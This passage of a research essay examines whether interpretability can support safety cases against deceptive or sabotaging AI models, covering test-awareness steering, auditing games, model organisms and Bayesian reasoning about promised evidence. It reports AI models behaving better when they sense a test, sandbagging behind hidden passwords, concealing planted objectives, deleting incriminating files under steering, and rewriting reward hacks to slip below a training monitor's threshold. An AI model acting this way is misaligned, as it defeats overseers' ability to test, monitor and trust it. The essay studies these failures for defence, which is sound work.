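To support C1.2, the developer in the sketch runs each test in two versions. In one, the opening statement is that the model is talking to a real person with no monitoring. In the other, it is that the model is being tested before release. The developer then steers "truth" features, which relate to whether the model treats a statement as true, so that the model behaves as if it believed the opening statement.

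A model that was hiding an ability should score higher when it believes nobody is watching. In the sketch, the model's scores are not significantly higher, it never takes an opportunity to misbehave, and features such as deception are no more active than before. Grosse takes this negative result to show that the model isn't adapting its behaviour to tests, provided that earlier experiments had shown that the truth features work in similar situations (V1.3).

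He thinks this could fail in two main ways. Researchers may not find features close enough to truth or belief, or steering may produce activations so unusual that the model detects that something is wrong or behaves strangely. He adds that if the method did work, developers could probably use it for other kinds of safety case.

Anthropic has since tried something similar on real models. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessment, its researchers chose 14 directions that they suspected were related to recognising tests, rather than looking for truth features. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and four from comparing pairs of prompts. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction and repeated several tests.

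| Test | Responses that mentioned being tested, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Ten randomly chosen features of the same strength reduced it less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough to make it misbehave. The highest rate of misaligned actions was still slightly below that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11%. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

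Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, though the model had also improved in other ways. Grosse imagined a different result, in which the steered model never misbehaves. A developer who had followed the sketch with Sonnet 4.5 could not have reported that result, which C1.2 needs.

The numbers are small, however. Nine misaligned actions in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, and picking the worst of 14 directions tends to exaggerate the effect. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by trial and error. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an action. They suggested that the model might simply have been doing every task available to it, or that the steering had damaged its reasoning.

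When an automated auditor held conversations of several turns with Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had to use weaker steering than in shorter interactions to keep the model coherent. Some directions still increased concerning behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. They did not cause it to pursue harmful goals unprompted.

Results for later models were similar but less clear. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing test awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real situations than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would make the same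 check in real use.

According to thezvi, steering made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention being tested but, on at least some measurements, barely changed its unspoken awareness. C1.2 depends on changing that awareness. If steering only stops the model from mentioning its suspicions, the developer learns little about what the model would do in real use and also loses a useful warning.

Heidari and colleagues found that models' spoken and unspoken awareness of being tested can be almost unrelated. They used another model to rate 3,000 responses from each of six models for signs of test awareness, and it found none in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The prompts that their probe scored as most test-like were rarely the ones where the model mentioned a test. For most of the models, the probe predicted these mentions no better than a random direction did.

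When Heidari and colleagues steered models along the same direction towards test awareness, the models mentioned tests more often. Steering them towards real use made little consistent difference to how often they mentioned tests, because they seldom did so to begin with. Grosse's method needs this second kind of steering to work, and counting mentions could not show whether it had worked. At high steering strengths, one of the models returned empty responses.

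The evidence on recovering hidden abilities is mixed. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with sparse autoencoder features had moderate success in restoring abilities that a model was withholding, while steering with probe directions had very little effect. This one result favours sparse autoencoders, and it also suggests that a direction that can detect test awareness may not be useful for changing it.

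Researchers do not always agree on how aware a model is of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's assessment of that model, reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. The review also notes that Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong. Without a trustworthy measure of this awareness, a developer cannot tell whether steering has removed it.

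Even so, the need for such a method is growing. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Steering has already shown that some good test results depend partly on test awareness. Using it to show that a good result does not depend on test awareness is much harder, because a model that still behaves well under steering may be honest, or the steering may have failed to change its belief that it is being tested. For example, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on the financial crimes test, with or without steering, and that result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

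### High assurance or one layer among several

Interpretability might give high assurance because a deceptive model could probably not produce the activations of an honest model, while planning something else, nearly as easily as it can give testers the answers they want. If developers could read a model's activations reliably, they would not have to depend on its behaviour in tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and developers currently discover them only by trying them. He also argues that companies avoid using AI in some high-stakes settings because they cannot fully limit its behaviour, and that better interpretability would help.

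Nanda once shared the most ambitious version of this hope. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda now considers it "probably dead" and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

There are good reasons for this pessimism. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they have to judge explanations by indirect tests. Models also seem to contain many small, untidy rules alongside the parts that researchers can explain, and nobody knows which of these would matter in a deceptive model. Above all, finding a deceptive circuit would be strong evidence, but a safety case against sabotage needs researchers to find none, and that result might only mean that they missed one.

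One proposed answer is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they could explain 99.9% of it, they might build a new model from the explained part, and would not have to prove that nothing was hiding in the rest. However, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can preserve information that its labels leave out, for example in how strongly each feature fires. Rules that look harmless separately could also combine in unexpected ways. Current methods are also far from explaining 99.9% of a large model.

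Tests of behaviour also have serious weaknesses, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Nanda called for a portfolio of methods, including interpretability, that each add some confidence. He was fairly optimistic about early systems, saying that if developers get the first stages right, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them.

Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now prefers tasks that are clearly connected to safety, where researchers can check on current models whether a method helps. One of his examples was the work on Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Anthropic was similarly practical with Opus 4.6, and tried several interpretability methods to investigate particular behaviours.

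A portfolio of checks can work much better than any one check. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are harmful, and a probe that takes little compute catches 95% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a slower check then examined every flagged session with the same accuracy, about 90 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones would remain, which is few enough for human investigators to read them all.

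This arithmetic assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Reading activations is different enough from reading a model's written reasoning that the two may often fail on different cases. But if both checks were trained on the same staged examples of sabotage, they may miss the same real case, and the second check would add little protection.

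## Whether success on deliberately flawed models carries over

To test a detector for sabotage, a developer needs examples of sabotage, and nobody has a model that they know to be secretly planning harm. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms with planted flaws. The argument from those tests to the safety of a real model goes like this:

1. The method finds a flaw, F, in models that researchers built to have F.
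2. If the real model has a dangerous flaw, that flaw resembles F closely enough for the method to find it too.
3. The method finds nothing in the real model.
4. The real model therefore probably has no such flaw.

Experiments on planted flaws can show that the method finds planted flaws, but not that a real flaw would look the same. Without separate evidence that it would, finding no flaws in the real model is only weak evidence that the model has none.

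### How the 2024 sketch uses model organisms

Anthropic's interpretability sketch relies on this argument in two places. In the first, V1.1, the developer tests its alarm features on three model organisms it considers representative of the most plausible kinds of malign AI. In the imagined results, at least one alarm feature fires whenever an organism misbehaves, and none fires in situations the developer believes are harmless. Switching the features off also stops the misbehaviour, which suggests that they help cause it.

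The developer can run V1.1 in two ways. It can learn one set of features from the base model and reuse it on all three organisms, which works only if later training doesn't change what the features mean. Or it can repeat the whole search for features on each organism, without using any knowledge of how the organism was made. The second way doesn't assume that features are stable, but it tests only the method for making detectors, so the detector made for the real model would be deployed without ever having detected a flaw.

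Three successes out of three is also a short record. A method that misses half of all flawed models would succeed all three times with a probability of one in eight. To be 95% confident that a method misses fewer than a tenth of them, the developer would need 29 successes in a row. Even then, the calculation assumes that the deliberately flawed models are a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

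V1.4 tests the whole procedure with a game. A red team tries to build a model that misbehaves in one context without being noticed, and a blue team runs every check in the safety case on it. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team is watching. It may build the model however it likes, as long as it can explain how such a flaw could arise in training, for example through poisoned data. In the sketch, the blue team catches every flawed model.

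### Games with human auditors

Anthropic had run an auditing game by March 2025. Four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this hidden objective.

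It is hard to credit a team's success in this auditing game to any one tool, because nobody can rerun the game with the same people and different tools once the teams know the answer. One technique from the game needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model has learned not to mention as an assistant.

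AI agents can play the same auditing game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

Neither version shows how often auditors would accuse an honest model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, for which a red team produced five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and three were honest. Two of the honest models and one of the underperforming ones also had odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, so that the blue team could not win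 just by noticing that someone had altered a model. One especially well-hidden password was a tool list indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models, then another 80 in which it could also train them. It could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the honest ones. Reading transcripts and trying new prompts failed against models that had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. Probes for deception were more promising, but the harmless habits also triggered them, and the team did not trust them enough to use them.

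Training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved honest models, so it is more useful for restoring performance than for detecting which models are underperforming. Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

### Reading internals against asking questions

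An auditor who uses an interpretability tool to find a flaw in a model might have found it just as easily by asking the model. A fair test has to compare both methods, as two benchmarks from 2026 do.

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four ways. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent questions each model, usually with one extra tool, then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. The agent succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

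The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. That tool uses a second model to write many varied pieces of text, which the target continues without the usual chat format. No tool that reads or changes activations did as well. How much those tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how they had then trained the model not to confess it.

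| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of adding an internals tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating answers that don't confess | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers that don't confess | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Also penalising confessions | Success fell by 3.5 points |
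| Example conversations | Also penalising confessions | Success fell by 3.8 points |

A developer who had tested only on the first kind of model would have concluded that interpretability helps. But the tools did slight harm on average with the models that hide their behaviour best, which are presumably closer to the ones of concern in a safety case.

Results for individual behaviours varied more. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, conversation alone exposed the behaviour in 1 run of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by surfacing features related to AI governance. Activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14, and two of the questioning tools raised it to 15. Other models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. No internals tool helped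 with this behaviour, but getting the target to write the user's messages exposed it in 15 runs of 16 on one model and 14 on another.

Steering models towards honesty made the agent considerably worse, lowering its success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort following up on them.

An auditor can also fail to use the right evidence after a tool finds it. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditing agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A safety case that cites a detector therefore also needs evidence about how well auditors use the detector's output.

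In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what an auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and some were not trained to explain it at all. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

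When the explanations were truthful, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any interpretability method. When they were missing or misleading, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Neither did the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these methods mostly pick up which facts are in the input rather than which ones the decision depends on.

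They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), beyond what the auditor already has from the input, the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. Then

gain in best achievable accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

If the tool reveals only information already in the model's output, *I* is zero and the tool adds nothing, even if all of that information is true.

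A deceptive model's explanations are misleading, so Pando supports using interpretability where it is most needed. But the gain from interpretability was small, and the models tested had only 2 billion parameters and followed very simple rules. An automated search through 78 further experiments improved on that gain only modestly.

### Whether a planted flaw looks like a real one

Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. A real flaw would more likely develop during months of training on many kinds of data. If fine-tuning leaves marks that ordinary training does not, a method can succeed on planted flaws by finding those marks.

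*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning left detectable marks in the activations of 33 model organisms. The researchers compared each organism's activations with those of the original model on text unrelated to the planted behaviour. An AI agent given the differences could identify the purpose of the fine-tuning far better than agents that could only question the model. The researchers call these signals "artificially strong" and expect realistic training to leave weaker, more scattered ones, which suggests that tests on model organisms are too easy.

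Other evidence suggests that some organisms are too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that an organism should show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original does. In the 80 Pando models they checked, the quality of general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original's. The models' written reasoning scored 47% on a scale where 100% means a judge could not distinguish it from the original's. One of the car-buying models gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision.

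Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models to follow the same rules, using a gentler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They found a similar pattern in 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which reports that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method. Across those models, the logit lens's success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test at 0.76.

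A common argument, made by Zhong and colleagues, is that a method that does poorly on a simple planted rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. That is reasonable if the deliberately flawed model is an easy version of the real problem. But if fine-tuning has damaged the model, the damage may be why the method fails, and the failure is then weaker evidence of how the method would do on an undamaged model.

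Wang and colleagues suggest partly undoing the fine-tuning by averaging the two sets of weights:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights

A smaller *q* gives a more natural model with a weaker flaw. This should make model organisms better, but "natural" here means close to the original model. A model that became deceptive over a long period of reinforcement learning might have moved far from where it started, in which case an organism that stayed close to the original would be less realistic than one that didn't.

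Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which way of planting behaviours best matches future models, and they recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways. A tool that works on models made in very different ways is less likely to depend on the traces left by any one way of making them. AuditBench itself varies the training but relies on one base model for its main results, and all its flaws come from narrow fine-tuning.

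### Deciding which examples are deception

Even a perfectly natural model organism helps only if researchers know what it is doing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, where a system acts to give someone a false belief. They see three ways a label can be wrong.

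Deceptive behaviour in a deliberately flawed model may be a reflex rather than a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a similar reflex. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts to what the other party believes.

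The model may also be role-playing. In one widely used honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a paragraph about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins before assuring him that the facility was secure. It seems to have treated the exercise as fiction. When the researchers asked the model who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

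Finally, a prompt can change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to that identity under normal questioning, so its claim to be Qwen may have been closer to a mistake than a lie.

If a detector flags nothing in cases like these, researchers can't tell whether it missed a deception or correctly ignored something else. They can use cases where the model writes out its plan to deceive, which makes the label clear. But a program that reads the text would catch those too, so they don't show that a detector can find deception the model never puts into words. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on documents that assert some fact and then train it to lie about that fact. However, they have to question the model to find out whether it has absorbed the fact, and the better it hides its belief, the harder that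 is to confirm.

Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple lies also works on strategic deception. They do not claim that it will fail, and it might work very well, but without such a test it is hard to justify basing a costly decision, such as pausing a release, on its output.

The objection is most serious for V1.1, which depends on features such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If switching off a feature stops a deliberately flawed model from misbehaving, the feature has a causal role. But if the misbehaviour was a reflex, the feature might only detect the trigger. The objection matters less for V1.4, because a referee can see whether a model misbehaved without deciding what it believed. It also matters less for most of AuditBench, because a model that always flatters people does so whether or not it means to.

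### Winning, losing and practising too much

Grosse admits that the sketch doesn't establish what counts as winning V1.4. In the sketch, the blue team wins every round, but a real team might lose the first, improve its procedure and win the rest. He doesn't know whether that should count as winning. More rounds would help, but making model organisms takes a lot of resources, and a blue team that plays repeatedly may adapt to the few kinds it meets, even if nobody tells it how they were made.

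Trying many versions of a procedure also makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. Suppose a blue team tries ten versions, each of which misses half of all flawed models, and tests each version on three new organisms. If the results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one version catches all three. A developer who reported only that version would show a perfect record, even though the version misses half of all flawed models.

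The UK institute's game shows that a developer can set the conditions for success in advance. To win outright, the blue team had to give every underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming and every honest model no more than 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. Taylor and colleagues kept their blinded results separate from their findings after the models' identities were revealed. Several other methods, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising after the reveal, but Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those methods.

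Developers can also hold back some tests while they improve a method. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on models with 6 of the 14 behaviours, leaving 8 they had not practised on. Anthropic describes a similar separation in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. When staff find a problem through monitoring or an audit, they build a simple separate test that recreates it and work on that test, so the original monitoring and audits can still serve as an independent check.

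Deciding how hard to make the game is more difficult, because each rule favours one side. A red team that can plant any behaviour directly resembles a malicious developer, and its models may be harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model which had worked out its own reasons for underperforming might reveal them in its written reasoning. It might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which a password-locked model does not. Their red team was not allowed to train models against probes or other internal detectors. That matches the sketch's assumption that the developer keeps its features out of training, but the game therefore provides no evidence about models that have learned to evade such detectors.

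To rule out unrealistically difficult cases, Grosse requires the red team to explain how its flaw could arise. He concedes that people could interpret this requirement in ways that give either side a large advantage. A strict referee might also exclude flaws because nobody has yet thought of how they could arise.

A real audit also differs from the game if the model recognises that it is being tested. To make audits look more like real use, Anthropic's fellows programme gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code instead of having it invent them. In audits for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, this raised the average win rate in comparisons of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audited models did not cheat significantly more or less often, so in this case the artificial setting may not have affected their behaviour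 much.

AuditBench cannot show how far to trust an audit that finds nothing, either. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it can never correctly report that it found nothing. The UK game included honest models, which made it closer to what a developer would face.

### Flaws that nobody planted

The obvious way to address doubts about planted flaws is to test methods on flaws that nobody designed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains why researchers seldom do this. When misalignment occurs naturally, they often don't know the true answer and can't easily control other variables.

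Emergent misalignment lies somewhere in between. Researchers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, and it starts behaving badly in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared three published models trained this way and found that training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how much they had in common, compared with 0.11 for random changes of a similar kind. If many forms of misbehaviour share one internal direction, a detector built on a few such models might work on untested ones.

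*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misaligned models, but the effect was very sensitive to small details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but much of the cure came from differences in the length of the answers. The internal changes went back and forth during training, whether the model was getting better or worse. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right. Still, all three organisms came from narrow fine-tuning, so their agreement doesn't show that a model which learned to deceive during ordinary training would move in the same direction.

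Reward hacking arises in real training, so it provides better test cases than flaws introduced on purpose. Anthropic tested a component of its training monitor for Mythos Preview on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the component detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. Anthropic then had the model rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably detected, giving it up to 50 attempts and showing it the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the rewritten hacks fell below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically severe because it does not train its models against the monitor.

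The same report shows how a real flaw can differ from the ones a developer prepared for. The most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared when staff used the model for complex internal work, not in Anthropic's evaluations. The training monitor had detected some loosely similar reward hacking, but Anthropic did not know how it would carry over to real use. A developer can add such incidents to its tests and check whether a probe or feature would have given a warning.

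However, these incidents are known because somebody noticed the behaviour. A detector that does well on them can find flaws that people could also find in other ways. The safety case relies on the detector to find flaws that do not show in behaviour, and there are no incidents involving such flaws to test it on.

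## How much a promised result can raise confidence

Nobody can yet test a detector on real hidden flaws, but a developer can estimate how likely the detector is to work on its model and calculate how each possible result would change its confidence that the model is safe. The same calculation shows that a result the developer does not have yet should not raise its confidence at all, though the test can still be well worth running.

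### Before anyone runs the test

Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model conceals nothing. It plans to run a detector with a sensitivity of 95%, which also raises a false alarm on 5% of honest models. These figures are illustrative. Among 1,000 models in the same position, the results would look like this:

| | Clean result | Flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceals nothing | 855 | 45 | 900 |
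| Conceals something | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |
| Share that conceal nothing | 99.4% | 32% | 90% |

A clean result would raise the developer's confidence to 99.4%, and a flag would cut it to 32%. The developer doesn't know which it will get, so its expected later confidence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is:

0.86 × 99.4% + 0.14 × 32.1% = 90%

The average equals the starting point, and it would do so with any other figures. For any claim H and any result E,

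P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

because H, if true, must be true either together with E or without it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the rule that name and concludes that people can plan to test a theory but cannot plan to confirm it. In the example, an 86% chance of gaining 9.4 points of confidence exactly offsets a 14% chance of losing 58.

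The calculation already includes any reason the developer has to expect a clean result. With this detector, the chance of a clean result is 5% plus nine-tenths of the developer's confidence that the model is honest. To be 94% sure of a clean result, the developer would already have to be about 99% confident that the model is honest, and it would need existing evidence for that. If its evidence supports only 90%, it should expect a flag about one time in seven. Grosse's sketch imagines good results, so it covers only the clean column of the table. That is reasonable in a sketch, but it doesn't justify more confidence in an actual model.

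Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as evidence of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as evidence, because witches pretend to be virtuous. A developer reasons the same way if it would treat a clean result as proof of honesty and dismiss any flag as a false alarm. If the developer is 90% confident before the result and a flag would not change that, a clean result cannot justify more confidence.

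The rule applies to confidence in a fixed claim, and a developer can gain a great deal by making a different claim. Suppose it commits to withholding the model if the detector flags it. Without the test, the developer has a 10% chance of releasing a model with something to hide. With the test, that chance falls to 0.5%, but the developer also has a 4.5% chance of withholding an honest model. The commitment makes the release safer without making this model any more likely to be honest. RobotCorp's case for funding its tests works similarly. The argument requires the developer to run the test before release and act on the result, so it needs evidence now that the developer will do both.

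A promise can also reduce confidence if the developer doesn't keep it. Suppose outsiders think there is an even chance that the developer will finish the test by a stated date, and they expect it to publish a clean result but not a flag. If the date passes and nothing has been published, their confidence should fall from 90% to about 83%, because the test may have produced a flag that the developer withheld.

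### When the method may not work on this model

The example so far assumes that the developer knows how accurate its detector is. If the developer measured that accuracy on deliberately flawed models, the detector might not work on the real model, and would then flag it 5% of the time whether or not it is flawed. If this is as likely as not, the detector's sensitivity averages 50%, and a clean result raises confidence only to 94.5%.

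| Chance that the method is blind | Average sensitivity | Confidence after a clean result | Confidence after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% | 99.4% | 32% |
| 25% | 72.5% | 96.9% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 94.5% | 47% |
| 75% | 27.5% | 92.2% | 62% |
| 100% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

In every row, the weighted average of the two outcomes is still 90%.

Greater accuracy in the laboratory does little to improve the middle row. If the detector made no mistakes when it worked, never flagged anything when it was blind, and had an even chance of being blind, a clean result would raise confidence to 94.7%. The developer would gain far more from evidence about whether the method works on this particular model, which is hard to get from tests on planted flaws.

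The 90% starting point is a judgment, and a sceptical reviewer might start at 50%. A clean result would raise that reviewer's confidence to 95% if the method were certain to work, but only to 66% if there were a 50% chance that it was unable to detect the problem. Until someone runs the test, the reviewer should stay at 50%.

### Evidence of evidence

People often become more confident on hearing about evidence they have not seen. *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* (Tal and Comesaña, 2017) gives the example of a news report that cancer researchers have found strong evidence against mobile phones. Someone who trusts the report should worry more about phones, even if they know nothing else about the study. The philosopher Richard Feldman summed up the idea in 2007 as "evidence of evidence is evidence". If he is right, a good reason to expect strong evidence of safety might itself be evidence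 of safety.

Another philosopher, Roger White, applied the slogan to evidence that has yet to arrive. He argued that if we are justified in believing that we will soon be justified in believing something, we can believe it now. This agrees with conservation of expected evidence, by which a developer that knew it would end up 99.4% confident should be 99.4% confident today. The developer in the example doesn't know that, because it has a 14% chance of ending up at 32%.

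*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson, 2011) gives counterexamples to the slogan that evidence of evidence is evidence. In one, somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack, and John knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This raises the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and his knowing that would prove that the card is an ace. Yet the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13, because learning that the card is black also rules out the two red aces.

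A promising detector can fail to support safety for the same reason. If the method has a 50% chance of being blind, the developer has a 43% chance of getting a clean result from a working detector, which would be strong evidence of honesty. If new experiments then prove that the method works on this model, that chance doubles to 86%. But the chance of a flag from a working detector also doubles, from 7% to 14%, so confidence in the model stays at 90%.

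Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (2014), shows that the slogan holds if, once we know whether the further evidence exists, the original news does not make the claim any less likely. Fitelson's card example fails this condition. If we know that the card is not the ace of spades, the chance of an ace is 3 in 51, and learning that the card is black reduces it to 1 in 25.

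The detector fails this condition by a wider margin. Suppose we know only that the developer will not get a clean result from a working detector. Confidence in the model is still about 83%, because the detector may not work. If we then learn that it does work, we can infer that it will flag the model, and confidence drops to 32%.

Philosophers have since tried to repair the slogan. Feldman's later version holds, roughly, that if I have evidence that you have evidence for a claim, then I have some evidence for it too. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, argue that this is true but trivial. For example, anyone who knows that a card is black also knows that it is black or an ace, which slightly supports its being an ace. In their 2017 paper, Tal and Comesaña suggest that evidence that there is a fact supporting a claim is itself evidence for the claim, provided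 that it does not also defeat that support. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, rejects two earlier objections to this proposal and offers another that he believes succeeds.

Eder and Brössel give the most useful version for safety cases in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, which focuses on what another person knows. If someone has all your evidence and more, reasons as you do and is more confident than you are, you should adopt their level of confidence. A regulator who has read a confidential test report can therefore give other people a reason to trust a model. When each person knows something the other doesn't, the right level of confidence depends on how the two sets of evidence combine.

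Eder and Brössel add that a person's having more evidence is not enough reason to defer to them if they reason badly. Doctors rarely defer to a patient's diagnosis, although the patient knows more about where it hurts. A developer's staff may likewise know more about their model than any outsider and still judge it too favourably. If nobody has run the test yet, nobody has the evidence, so there is no better-informed person to defer to.

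### What a track record supports

A promise of evidence might support the claim that the method will work, that it will find no problems, or that the system is safe. These claims are easy to confuse because a developer that believes one often believes all three.

A method's good record on other models supports the claim that it will work on the new one, to the extent that those models resemble it. The record also makes a clean result slightly less likely, because a working detector catches hidden flaws. In the example, a working detector passes the model 86% of the time, compared with 95% for a blind one. The record does not change confidence in the model's honesty, as long as the method is equally likely to work on honest and dishonest models.

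That assumption can fail. Suppose that concealment tends to scramble a model's activations, so that the method fails on 80% of concealing models but only 20% of honest ones. Learning that the method works on the new model would then raise confidence that the model is honest from 90% to 97%, before anyone had used the method to look for a flaw. Learning that it fails would lower confidence to 69%. A developer that wanted to claim the increase would need evidence that concealment affects the method in this way, and would have to accept the decrease if the method failed.

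A detector's track record may also include evidence about the models themselves. Suppose a developer ran its detector on ten earlier models, found nothing, and later confirmed by other means that all ten were honest. Their honesty is some reason to trust an eleventh model that the same people trained in the same way, and it would be just as good a reason if the detector had never existed. The record provides almost no evidence about the detector's sensitivity, because the ten models had no dishonesty to detect.

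Predictions of a clean result are often the weakest support. A developer usually expects a clean result because it already thinks the model is honest, so citing the prediction as further evidence in a safety case would count the same evidence twice.

### Detections and clean results

A detection and a clean result from the same detector can differ greatly in strength as evidence. One way to compare them is to divide the probability of each result if the claim it supports is true by its probability if that claim is false. The larger the ratio, the stronger the evidence.

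| Result | Ratio if the method certainly works | Ratio with an even chance of blindness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, favouring honesty | 19 | 1.9 |
| Flag, favouring concealment | 19 | 10 |

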